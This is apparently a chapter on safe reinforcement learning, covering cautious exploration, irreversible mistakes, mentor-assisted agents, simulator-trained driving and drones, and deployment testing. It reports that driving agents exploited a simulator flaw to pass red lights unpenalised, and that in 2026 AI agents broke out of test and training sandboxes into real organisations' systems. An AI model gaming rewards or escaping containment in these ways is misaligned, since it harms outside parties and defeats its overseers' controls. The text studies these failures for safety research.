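A cautious agent can learn more slowly because it avoids some of the most informative experiences. Wendl and colleagues tested this in a Safety Gym task by making the goal smaller and harder to find. One agent could fall back on a policy that had learned to reach the larger goal. Another could fall back on a rule that braked, which prevents harm but does not bring the robot closer to the goal. Both stayed within the safety limit, but the agent with the braking rule learned more slowly.

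The same experiment shows that prior knowledge can speed up learning as well as make it safer. Two other agents had a safe fallback but had to learn everything else from scratch, and neither mastered the task in the 200 episodes allowed.

Extra caution had little measured effect on the final reward. When Wendl and colleagues made the cost estimates more pessimistic on the cart task, the agent stayed within its budget more reliably and lost only a little reward. On the same task, Vignola and colleagues found that five models were enough, and that adding more widened the safety margin but slightly lowered the reward. Both results come from a task where the agent can reach good policies through small, safe changes.

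An agent that explores only where it can establish safety may permanently miss some rewards. Suppose the rover's richest site lies beyond a strip of dangerous ground, and the only other route is a path it cannot safely examine. It will never reach the site, however long it explores. The optimality theorem of Vignola and colleagues therefore compares the agent only with policies that it could reach from its initial safe policies by gradual changes that all remain safe. A reckless learner might find a better policy outside this set, but would have some accidents on the way. A simulator or a human demonstration could help the agent reach such a policy without those accidents.

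### When the prior knowledge is wrong

Vignola and colleagues state that safe exploration is generally an ill-posed problem without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify a first policy as safe. Each guarantee therefore depends on an assumption the designer makes before the agent has learned anything. If that assumption is wrong, the agent can cause harm or be needlessly cautious.

Suppose an agent with a budget of 10 believes that its cautious policy will add a cost of at most 2, when the true figure is 8. It will experiment until it has used nearly 8, then switch to that policy and finish at about 16. If it instead believes the policy will add 8 when the true figure is 2, it will switch after a cost of only 2 and finish at 4. It then leaves most of its budget unused, so it learns less from each episode.

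The rover's distance rule can fail in the same two ways. If the designer assumes that safety changes by at most 2 units per metre but it can change by 4, ground 3 metres away that the rover treats as safe may be 6 units below the threshold. If the designer assumes 4 but the true limit is 2, the safe radius shrinks to 1.5 metres, and the area the rover can certify from one measurement falls to a quarter. The rover may then be unable to certify a route past an obstacle that it could have passed safely.

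Some errors do little harm. Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, and SOOPER stayed within its budget even though the cautious policies had been trained without disturbances. It also learned to perform well from three cautious policies of different quality. In all of these tests, however, the cautious policy was conservative enough for its environment, as the guarantee requires.

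Disagreement between models is a poor warning of a mistake they all share. If five networks were trained only on recordings from dry floors, they may all predict that the car will stop in time on a wet one. The agent would then detect little uncertainty and approach the tyres at full speed. Fixing this requires recordings from a wet floor rather than more networks trained on the same data.

Somebody also has to obtain the prior knowledge, and may have accidents while doing so. In their simulated benchmarks, Vignola and colleagues allowed the initial recordings to come from a policy that might be unsafe. The agent kept within its budget during later training, but that budget did not cover any mistakes made during the recordings. A company that trains a robot on a human driver's crash records has avoided repeating those crashes, but its count of mistakes should still include any crashes it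 caused to obtain the data.

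## Can an agent learn where some mistakes cannot be undone?

A delivery robot can learn from scraping a wall, but if it drives off a quay, it has no later run in which to apply the lesson. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces irreversible mistakes to a small problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

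Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, and the agent picks the left action with probability p. Over T steps, it loses (1 − p)T on average if Heaven is on the left and pT if Heaven is on the right. These losses add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, whatever p is. Over a million steps, that is an average loss of at least 500,000. In a bandit with the same two rewards, the agent would lose at most 1, because it could switch after one bad result, whereas in Heaven or Hell it learns which action was right only after it can no longer switch.

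Caution doesn't help either, because the agent can't tell which action is the cautious one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example where one action keeps the agent where it is, with a reward of 1 per step, and the other sends it to a trap with a reward of 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. Every algorithm does badly in at least one of these environments, with a regret proportional to the number of steps.

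### What the usual guarantees assume

Bounds like UCBVI's assume that the agent restarts after every episode. With 20 steps per episode, an agent that chooses Hell loses at most 20 units of reward, and it can pick the other action in the next episode.

Bounds for agents that never restart usually assume the agent can get from any state to any other. The diameter D is the average number of steps the quickest policy needs for the longest such journey. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* gives √(DSAT) as the order of expected regret over T steps, with S states and A actions. For a maze with 100 squares, four actions and a diameter of 20, that is about 89,000 over a million steps. If the maze had a pit that took 2,000 steps to climb out of, the regret would be about 890,000. A pit with no way out makes the diameter infinite, so the formula no longer gives any limit.

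Some researchers instead measure regret against the best policy from the agent's current state, ignoring whether a better policy would have reached a better state. By this standard, an agent in Hell incurs no regret from its second step on, because every action there is equally bad.

Optimism makes traps more dangerous, because an optimistic agent seeks out untried actions. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret under these conventions eventually enter every trap they encounter, if they work in sufficiently general environments.

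### Why an agent that tries everything meets the traps

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that seeking low regret, even of the more lenient kind, can lead to disaster. It studies agents that eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are, in every environment that a computer program could describe. For any given event, such an agent will, with probability 1, either bring it about or permanently lose the opportunity to do so. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the paper calls this loss of opportunity "incapacitation", because an agent with much influence over the world normally has some way to destroy itself.

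The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action ten times and never tries it again. Another possible environment would match everything the agent has observed, but give the maximum reward forever after the eleventh try. An agent that must do well in every environment can't ignore this possibility, so it has to try again. The same argument applies to the twelfth try and every later one. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

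The theorem does not specify when the disaster happens, and it depends on requiring the agent to do well in every environment. An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can decide to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a 50% probability to that date never coming. The agent values each step's reward at 90% of the weight it gives the step before.

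Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59, because there is a 25% chance that the action already gives a reward. But after a failed try at step 100, the chance that it will ever give one is only 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying, even though it may be giving up a large reward.

### Asking a mentor

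Plaut and colleagues identify three ways to make learning possible despite Heaven or Hell. Researchers can assume that the agent can recover from every error, give it enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, or let it ask for help. The previous section covered methods of the second kind, such as a cautious policy or a budget for harm. Kosoy argues that for any task a person can do, somebody already has the necessary knowledge, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Much of this knowledge is too intuitive to write down, which is a reason to let the agent ask a person.

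*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that can ask a mentor for help at any step. The mentor shows what they would do in the current state, and the agent gets no other feedback. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at that step. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, and regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus the agent's.

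Plaut and colleagues require both the total regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. Shrinking the average regret per step isn't enough, because small risks add up over a long run. An agent with a 0.1% risk of a fatal mistake at every step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps but only a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

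An assumption called local generalisation lets the agent use advice in more than one state. Suppose the mentor has said that a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray needs no operation. If the agent follows that advice for a 3.1-millimetre spot, the added risk is at most L times the difference in size, where L is a fixed number. If L is 0.05 per millimetre, the added risk is at most half a percentage point. The assumption resembles the Mars rover's distance rule, but here the agent does not need to know L.

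### When asking less often leads to catastrophe

Local generalisation alone is not enough to avoid catastrophe. The 2024 paper proves that on the hardest tasks, any agent that asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the run gets longer, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

In a numerical version of the proof, an agent makes a million decisions and asks for advice 1,000 times. For each decision, the agent is given a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses between two actions. The range has 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one action is safe, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. A separate coin toss determines which action is safe in each section, so advice about one section is useless in the others.

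The agent has advice for at most a tenth of the sections and must guess in the rest. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, and each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000.

Learning becomes possible if the agent knows in advance that the mentor's policy belongs to a simple enough class. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class allows every combination of answers. Rules of the form "operate on every spot above a certain size" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule operates on the smaller of two spots and leaves the larger one alone. In the hard task above, the VC dimension is 10,000, one for each section, and it grows without limit as runs get longer.

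A finite VC dimension is enough if the agent's situations are random and spread fairly widely. If an opponent can choose every situation in response to what the agent has done, the theorem instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many errors such an opponent can force. The size rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can always choose a spot in the range of sizes where the agent is still unsure.

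Under either condition, the 2024 algorithm makes both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero. The agent gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following, and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step, it picks a policy at random according to the weights. If the mentor has chosen the action that policy proposes in a nearby state, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to correct the weights.

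### From survival to reward

An agent can avoid catastrophe without accomplishing much, so the 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in MDPs with irreversible transitions, no resets and infinitely many states. The agent and the mentor start in the same state but then follow different paths. If the mentor enters the state Heaven and the agent enters the state Hell, the agent's regret after T steps is T − 1.

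The proof is a chain of three reductions, each showing that an algorithm for an easier problem also solves a harder one. Suppose a run lasts a million steps, two numbers describe each state, distances are at most 1, and L = 1. Suppose also that an agent shown the mentor's choice after every step would disagree with the mentor at most once. The figures below ignore constants.

In the first reduction, the agent asks at only 100,000 randomly chosen steps and learns from those. It learns a tenth as often as before, so it may make ten errors instead of one.

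The second reduction limits the harm of each error by making the agent ask the mentor in unfamiliar states. If the agent acts alone only when the mentor has taken the same action in a state within 0.01 of the current one, each error adds at most 0.01 to the risk, and ten errors add at most 0.1. Covering the space this finely takes about 10,000 questions for each action. With two actions, the agent asks about 120,000 questions in total, or on 12% of steps.

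The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and relies on the agent never observing rewards. The agent's behaviour therefore does not depend on how catastrophe is defined, so the guarantee covers every definition that satisfies local generalisation, including those based on reaching worse states than the mentor would. Plaut and colleagues split the agent's regret into the loss from being in worse states and the loss from choosing worse actions in them. In the example, the total risk of 0.1 limits the regret to about 100,000 over the million steps, or 0.1 per step.

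### The price of more dimensions

The final bounds on total regret and on the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The average regret per step and the share of steps with a question therefore shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Share of starting scale after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 10% |
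|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 32% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

At ten steps per second, 10²² steps would take about 30 trillion years. Ten dimensions is also few for a robot, since the five-joint arm already needed ten numbers for its angles and speeds.

Irreversibility may not be the main reason for this slow progress. Plaut and colleagues note that a 2012 bound for infinitely many states has the same exponent, even though it assumes the agent can recover from every error. The exponent comes from the number of questions needed to cover the space, which is the curse of dimensionality again. They suggest that starting with recorded experience could greatly reduce this number. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because approximating the class of policies takes a great deal of computation.

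### Learning to do better than the adviser

The agent in the 2025 paper learns only from the mentor's choices, so it cannot find out that another action would earn more. Kosoy's agent can do better than its adviser, provided the adviser never enters a trap and, in every state, takes one of the best actions with at least some fixed probability. The adviser can otherwise choose badly. If it picks the best action one time in ten, the agent can still learn to pick it nearly always.

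The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. As in posterior sampling, it regularly draws one at random and plans as if it were true. It takes the planned action only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list, and otherwise lets the adviser choose. Any action that meets this condition is safe because the adviser never enters traps.

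Ignoring other factors, the formulas give an average regret of about 3% of the maximum reward and about 32 questions to the adviser when the agent plans about a million steps ahead. One of the ignored factors is the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. With that factor included, the agent may ask 32,000 questions, and the regret bound guarantees nothing unless the agent plans more than about 10¹² steps ahead. The method also assumes finite numbers of states and actions.

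In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) let the agent request rollouts, which show what would happen under a policy it chooses. In a large class of tasks, a form of regret over T steps grows as √T, while the number of requested rollout steps grows as log T. For a million steps, these factors are 1,000 and 14. The algorithm also outperformed R-Max in small grid worlds. However, Plaut and colleagues point out that both the regret and the number of rollouts grow in proportion to T in the worst case, because they depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. A rollout is safe only in an accurate simulator or on equipment that its owner is willing to lose.

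### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that plans for the worst case among the models of the world it considers plausible. A 95% pessimistic agent keeps the most likely models until their probabilities add up to 95%. It then finds each policy's lowest expected reward under those models and chooses the policy for which this is highest. It asks a mentor to act when the mentor seems likely to get considerably more reward, or when every policy could lead to zero reward.

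The safety proof mirrors the argument about the curious agent, which had to allow for an environment where the next try leads to Heaven. The pessimistic agent allows for an environment that matches the real world until some new event happens, then gives zero reward forever. Before the event happens, the agent's observations can't rule this environment out. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering it, the agent won't cause the event when another policy has a better worst case. If no other policy does, it asks the mentor.

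With high probability, the agent therefore never causes a kind of event that has not happened before, even if nobody has told it which events are bad. The probability of failure is at most the share of belief that the agent ignores, divided by the initial probability of the model that predicts disaster. If that model starts with a probability of one in a million, then to keep the risk of failure below 1%, the agent can ignore at most a hundred-millionth of its belief. It can ignore more if it first watches the mentor long enough to make the true model much more probable.

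In the long run, the pessimistic agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. It can also use familiar actions better than the mentor does. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. But the agent is as reluctant to cause good new events as bad ones. Cohen and Hutter also give no limit on how long learning takes, and the calculations are practical only for very simple sets of models.

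Cohen and colleagues propose a related agent, Mentee, that lets a mentor do all its exploring. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it is also guaranteed to do at least as well as the mentor while handing over control less and less often. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible outcomes and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and agents designed to become optimal in every environment.

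### How good must the mentor be?

Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's success against the mentor's, so an agent with almost no regret causes catastrophes about as often as the mentor. They argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

The mentor does not have to recognise every danger. Cohen and Hutter note that a dangerous sequence of actions may be so complex and unfamiliar that a person would never carry it out, but might also fail to see the danger when an agent begins it. A person who approves or vetoes an agent's plans could therefore approve it. Where a mentor can recognise risky actions as they arise, Cohen and colleagues prefer a veto because it interferes less with the agent.

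All these models also assume that the mentor responds before anything else happens. For a car that makes ten decisions per second, a million steps is about 28 hours of driving. With ten dimensions, at the rate in the table, the car would ask more than five questions per second on average over those 28 hours. At 108 kilometres per hour, it would travel 30 metres during each second the mentor takes to answer. Asking is much more practical for a system that recommends operations, since a surgeon can take a day to reply.

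### Recognising what is unfamiliar

The agent must also know when to ask. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm must measure the distance between states perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Building such a detector remains a major open problem. In the two-dimensional example, the agent asked roughly 20,000 questions because a state was unfamiliar. If its detector missed 1% of those states, the agent would act without relevant advice about 200 times, and the limit of 0.01 on the added risk would not apply to any of those actions.

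Local generalisation can also fail when a small difference matters a lot. For example, two camera images taken on either side of a cliff edge may be almost identical. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the states would place such cases far apart, and that the agent needs only the distance to the nearest state where it has received advice. This makes the detector's task easier, but the distance must still reflect dangers the agent has never experienced. The paper assumes no prior knowledge of the environment, yet a distance measure that separates safe ground from the cliff edge already contains some of that knowledge.

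### Learning without a mentor

An agent without a mentor might learn from bad experiences that are not catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a person who becomes more careful with food after surviving serious food poisoning. Their model does not cover this kind of learning, which has the same limit as learning from near misses.

An agent can also look for irreversible changes in recorded experience. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that uses the order of events. If recordings always show a vase whole before they show it broken, the agent can infer that breaking the vase can't be undone. The method has no formal guarantee on regret.

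## Can the mistakes be made in a simulator instead?

In a simulator, every mistake can be undone. A car that drives off a simulated quay is back on the road in the next episode, so the agent can try any action, including those a mentor would veto. But simulated trials can replace real ones only if what the agent learns is still right in the real world and nothing it does in training affects that world.

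Driving is a good test of the first condition, because researchers publish both how much their agents practised and how often they crashed.

### How well do simulated drivers drive?

Cornelisse and colleagues tested their 2025 agents, which had practised for 1 to 2 billion steps, in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes based on recordings of real traffic. In an average scene, 0.44% of the agents collided and 0.31% left the road.

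A scene lasts nine seconds, so a collision rate of 0.44% is roughly one collision per 34 minutes of driving. The paper gives about one per 30 minutes and says that people do far better. Most scenes contain several agents, so something went wrong for at least one of them in about 9% of scenes. The simulation also left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

The agents did worst in situations that were rare in training, such as roundabouts. In 13 scenes, the researchers moved the goals behind the agents, which almost never happened in the training data. The share of agents that reached their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%. Fifteen minutes of practice brought it back to 100%, but the agents practised on the same 13 scenes, so this doesn't show how they would handle another unfamiliar situation.

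Gigaflow's agents practised for about a thousand times as many steps. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the final policy drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. In that test, the same network also controlled the other road users.

They also tested the policy in 44,097 short scenes based on recorded traffic, where other programs controlled the surrounding cars. The policy's car was in 187 collisions. The team attributed most of them to another car swerving into it or to scenes that began with a collision already under way, and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Each scene lasted roughly eight seconds, so the test covered about 98 hours of driving, with one such collision about every 20 hours.

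The two tests also used different roads and different kinds of scenes, so the difference in traffic may not explain the whole gap between 20 hours and 17.5 years. But we can't use the 17.5-year figure to predict how the agent would perform in traffic it did not train with.

### Driving among copies of itself

When two cars meet on a narrow road, they can pass safely if both move to their right or both move to their left. Agents that practise only with copies of themselves may settle on either rule. They will then almost never collide with each other, and more practice will only make them follow the rule more consistently. If they settled on moving left, they will hit the first driver who moves right.

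Distelzweig and colleagues looked for this kind of failure with BehaviorBench, a set of driving tests they published in May 2026. One part has 1,000 difficult scenes, such as merges and turns across oncoming traffic. The same agent drives through each scene among several kinds of traffic, including copies of itself, recorded human drivers, and cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule that keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the car ahead.

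An agent trained by self-play scored 60 out of 100 when driving among copies of itself, 47 among the rule-following cars and 39 among the recorded drivers. The last score may somewhat understate the agent's ability, because a recorded driver follows its original path even when the agent is in the way.

The researchers also tested the agent at intervals during a run of 10¹¹ steps. It caused almost no collisions among its copies in any test. It caused about ten times as many among the rule-following cars, and this rate did not fall steadily with practice. The gap was even larger for agents trained with a more detailed reward, which also covered comfort and lane keeping.

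Practice with more varied traffic is one possible remedy. Gigaflow gives each simulated driver its own reward weights, so that some drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. A driver can't see the others' weights, so it has to be ready for any of these styles. TerraZero, a July 2026 simulator from Applied Intuition, also adds road users and obstacles that the learning network does not control, including rule-following cars, pedestrians who cross away from crossings, building sites and clusters of crashed vehicles.

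Wu and colleagues report their own results for one TerraZero policy on two public tests. nuPlan's standard test consists mostly of routine driving, while InterPlan alters recorded scenes to include accidents, road works and other rare situations. The table compares the policy with a rule-based program that keeps to its lane and picks the best of 15 candidate plans.

| Driver | Standard test | InterPlan |
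|---|---|---|
| TerraZero policy | 94.2 | 70.9 |
| Gigaflow policy | 93.8 | – |
| Self-play agent of Distelzweig and colleagues | 67.2 | 42.1 |
| Rule-based program | 92.1 | 42 |

The standard test does little to separate good drivers from simple ones, since a program that cannot change lanes scores within about two points of the best result. TerraZero's large lead on InterPlan, a more informative test, suggests that varied traffic in training helps, although the two self-play agents also differed in their rewards, networks and what they could observe.

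However, the other cars in both tests follow the Intelligent Driver Model, as did some of the cars in TerraZero's training traffic. Wu and colleagues also point out that InterPlan's situations resemble scenes the policy had practised. The result therefore shows that an agent can learn to handle rare situations its designers think of, but not how well it copes with those they did not foresee.

### More maps and a little human driving

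Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, kept training at 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, while varying the number of maps from 10 to 50,000. Each map is the road layout and starting positions from one recorded scene. They also trained some agents with a small amount of recorded human driving.

The researchers first train a network to imitate the recorded human drivers, then freeze it. They train a second network from scratch by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. A penalty like the one described earlier for language models discourages the second network from acting differently from the first, but it can still do so when this earns clearly more reward.

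The table gives the share of test runs in which the agent caused a collision. In these runs, the agent drove among recorded human drivers in the 200 most difficult of 10,000 unseen scenes.

| Maps in training | No human driving | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

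Without human driving, increasing the number of maps from 10 to 10,000 cut these collisions by a factor of 11. An agent that practises for decades on ten maps evidently learns much that is true only of those maps. Adding maps beyond 10,000 helped little or not at all.

Agents trained on the most maps caused a collision in 2.1% of all 10,000 scenes when trained without human driving data, 0.7% with 30 minutes of it and 0.6% with 3 hours. The difference between the last two is well within the margin of error. An imitation method without self-play caused a collision in 12.5% of scenes with the same 30 minutes of data and 1.6% with 52 days.

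The human recordings mostly determine which of many workable driving styles the agent adopts. The imitating network, trained on 30 minutes of recordings, completed only 37% of scenes without a collision or leaving the road, whereas the agent trained with its help completed 97%. Agents trained without human data usually rushed to their goals, taking 3.8 seconds on average, and squeezed through narrow gaps. Those trained with human data took 6.4 seconds, kept more distance and gave way at junctions.

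Their collisions were also milder. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when a collision changes the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Using human data reduced the share of agent-caused collisions above that level from 23% to 2%. Since there were also fewer collisions overall, the number of these severe collisions fell from about 50 per 10,000 scenes to about one.

Agents may be able to learn human-like behaviour without recordings of humans. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies that maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Its method rewards agents for driving as a large model of human traffic would. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, TerraZero's simulated cars, which had no human examples to learn from, scored 0.740 for how closely they matched recorded human driving, against 0.741 for SPACeR's. Each method controlled all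 the cars in that test, so the result does not show which would be safer among cars it does not control.

A drawback of practising directly with recorded drivers is that their cars never react to the agent. In the 2026 experiments of Cornelisse and colleagues, agents trained this way caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with recorded drivers, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. The researchers say it is still an open question how far any of these results carry over to real roads.

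### What a simulator gets wrong

The simulation gap is the difference between a simulator and the world where people will use the agent. A simulator may be wrong about how other drivers behave, how a car responds to the steering wheel, what the car's sensors can detect, or what counts as a violation.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports several of these errors. The paper describes a policy intended for a real car in Tartu, Estonia, and trained on a detailed map of the city. Before any road test, it tests the policy in CARLA, a simulator with different maps and more complex vehicle behaviour. On CARLA's main set of test routes, the paper's two networks scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. One network had the equivalent of 630 years of driving practice and the other had 57, so more experience did not bring a higher score here, although the networks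 also had different designs.

Stop signs were a frequent problem. The map of Tartu does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, so the team had set no penalty for driving past either. The team then watched 117 violations in CARLA. In 62% of them, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

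The team also examined 110 red-light violations. About 84% seem to come from the two simulators defining a violation differently. The training simulator penalises a car that touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not yet fully inside the junction when the light changes. In the other 16%, the car steered into the oncoming lane to get around the line. In the training simulator, the line covered only the lane leading into the junction, so the car could pass a red light this way without a penalty.

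As with the boat that circled for points in *CoastRunners*, more practice would not remove this last error. In a city, the same manoeuvre would put the car in front of oncoming traffic. Developers therefore need to check a simulator for ways to earn reward that would be harmful outside it, and a trained agent is quite good at finding them. The team found this error by watching recordings of failures in a second simulator.

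### Randomising the simulator

The standard way to deal with the simulation gap is domain randomisation, which means training in many slightly different simulators. For example, the designer picks a range that probably contains a road's friction, rather than trying to measure it exactly, and draws a new value for each car or episode. If a policy works across the whole range, the designer can treat the real road as one more draw from that range.

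A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) needs v²/(2μg) metres to stop, where v is its speed, μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. With μ = 1, this is 11.5 metres. An agent that has only driven on roads with μ = 1 may learn to brake 12 metres before an obstacle. If it did the same on a road with μ = 0.7, it would hit the obstacle at 28 kilometres per hour.

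The Tartu team draws μ from between 0.7 and 1.3 and does not show it to the agent. An agent that can't tell how slippery the road is has to start braking 16.4 metres away to be safe throughout this range, so on roads with good grip it brakes earlier than it needs to. An agent with a memory may do better, because it can notice how the car responded to earlier braking and adjust.

However much the agent practised with μ between 0.7 and 1.3, it would not be prepared for an icy road with μ = 0.3. There, the car would need 38 metres to stop. If it started braking 16.4 metres from the obstacle, it would hit the obstacle at about 41 kilometres per hour. The agent's results in the simulator would not show this problem.

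Small variations in the simulation can make a large difference. The Tartu team also made each car respond up to 10% more or less strongly to steering and acceleration, without showing the agent by how much. Without this variation, the team's policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Gigaflow stretches, shears and mirrors its eight maps and adds noise to what agents observe and to how their cars move. TerraZero varies the size and handling of vehicles, the traffic lights and the number of road users.

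The designer still has to choose the ranges. Ranges that are too narrow may exclude real conditions, while ranges that are too wide may make the agent prepare for so many unlikely cars and roads that it drives timidly in the real world. OpenAI partly automated this choice when training a robot hand. Training began in a single version of the simulator, and the program widened a range whenever the agent performed well enough at its edge. Even so, the physical hand completed only two of ten attempts on the most thoroughly scrambled Rubik's Cubes.

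### Simulated practice on real machines

Some agents trained in a simulator have worked very well on real hardware. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich presented Swift, a system that races a small drone through gates using the drone's own camera and motion sensors. They trained its control policy on 100 million simulated interactions, which took less than an hour on one workstation.

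That first policy's real flights differed slightly from the simulation. The team therefore recorded about 50 seconds of flight, measured the errors in the simulated sensors and physics, adjusted the simulator to account for them and trained the policy further. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. Four of its ten losses followed a collision with the other drone, and four followed a collision with a gate. Training from scratch on real drones would have required a very large number of them, because many would have crashed into gates.

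The same approach has worked in a nuclear fusion experiment. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center described an agent that controls the hot plasma inside a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber surrounded by magnetic coils. The agent set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times per second. It learned entirely in a simulator and then ran on the real machine without further training. In one experiment, the edge of the plasma stayed within 0.8 centimetres of its target on average. In the simulator, the designers varied some properties of the plasma that they could not measure exactly. They also used the reward to keep the agent away from conditions that the simulator modelled poorly, so the agent had less opportunity to rely on the simulator's errors.

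In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a competition held outside the laboratory, in Abu Dhabi, that included races against three human champions. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation sent commands directly to the drone's motors. The drone used a single camera and flew at up to 95.8 kilometres per hour.

Robin Ferede and colleagues at Delft also measured how much randomisation slows drones down. They trained networks for two racing drones of different sizes and varied the simulated drone's properties by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. The networks trained without variation failed on the real drones. More variation made the flights more reliable but slower. A single network trained on a wide range of drones could fly both, though somewhat more slowly than networks trained for each drone.

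In all of these successes, the designers could describe the machine with equations, and a few measurable quantities covered most of what they did not know. The race course and the shape of the tokamak were fixed in advance. A city driver, however, deals with thousands of people, and a short list of numbers cannot describe their behaviour. Designers can choose a range of friction values for a simulator much more easily than a range of things a cyclist might do next.

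Driving from camera images adds a further gap, because simulated images differ from real ones. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* reports that a policy trained in simulation drove robustly from real-world observations after a small adaptation of the part that interprets the images. This evidence comes from benchmarks, whereas on a road the car's actions would also change what its cameras see next and how other people respond.

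### Keeping the mistakes inside

The second condition is that training must be isolated. A driving simulator meets it almost automatically, since no car is connected to it. The condition is much harder to meet for language-model agents learning to use computers, because they often practise with real software, and a mistake in the network setup can give them access to other people's systems.

In 2026, AI systems broke into real organisations' systems during tests. A technical report published by OpenAI in August describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July security test that should have been contained. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments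 for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused further training after an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access.

Once an agent can reach outside systems, its training has the same problem as learning in the real world. Restarting the episode does not undo a break-in, and the people affected never agreed to take part. The large number of episodes also makes rare failures likely. If one episode in a million reached an outside system, we would expect this to happen ten times in a run of 10 million episodes. Trial and error may raise this rate during training if an agent earns more reward when it gets outside, just as the Tartu cars earned more by driving around the red line.

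For such agents, the two conditions can also conflict. Practice with real software and a live network connection narrows the simulation gap, but it also lets mistakes affect systems outside the simulation. A sealed copy of the software is safer, but it may lack the websites, other users and unexpected responses the agent will meet in use. A developer who chooses the sealed copy has to find out by other means how the agent behaves when it encounters these.

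## How many test runs show that a trained agent is safe to deploy?

Before release, a developer can run the trained agent many times and count its failures. Even a long series of runs without a failure does not prove that the agent is safe, because testing can easily miss rare failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each run, and that the runs are independent. It then completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than p, the developer needs enough runs that an agent with failure rate p would pass the test at most 5% of the time:

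(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

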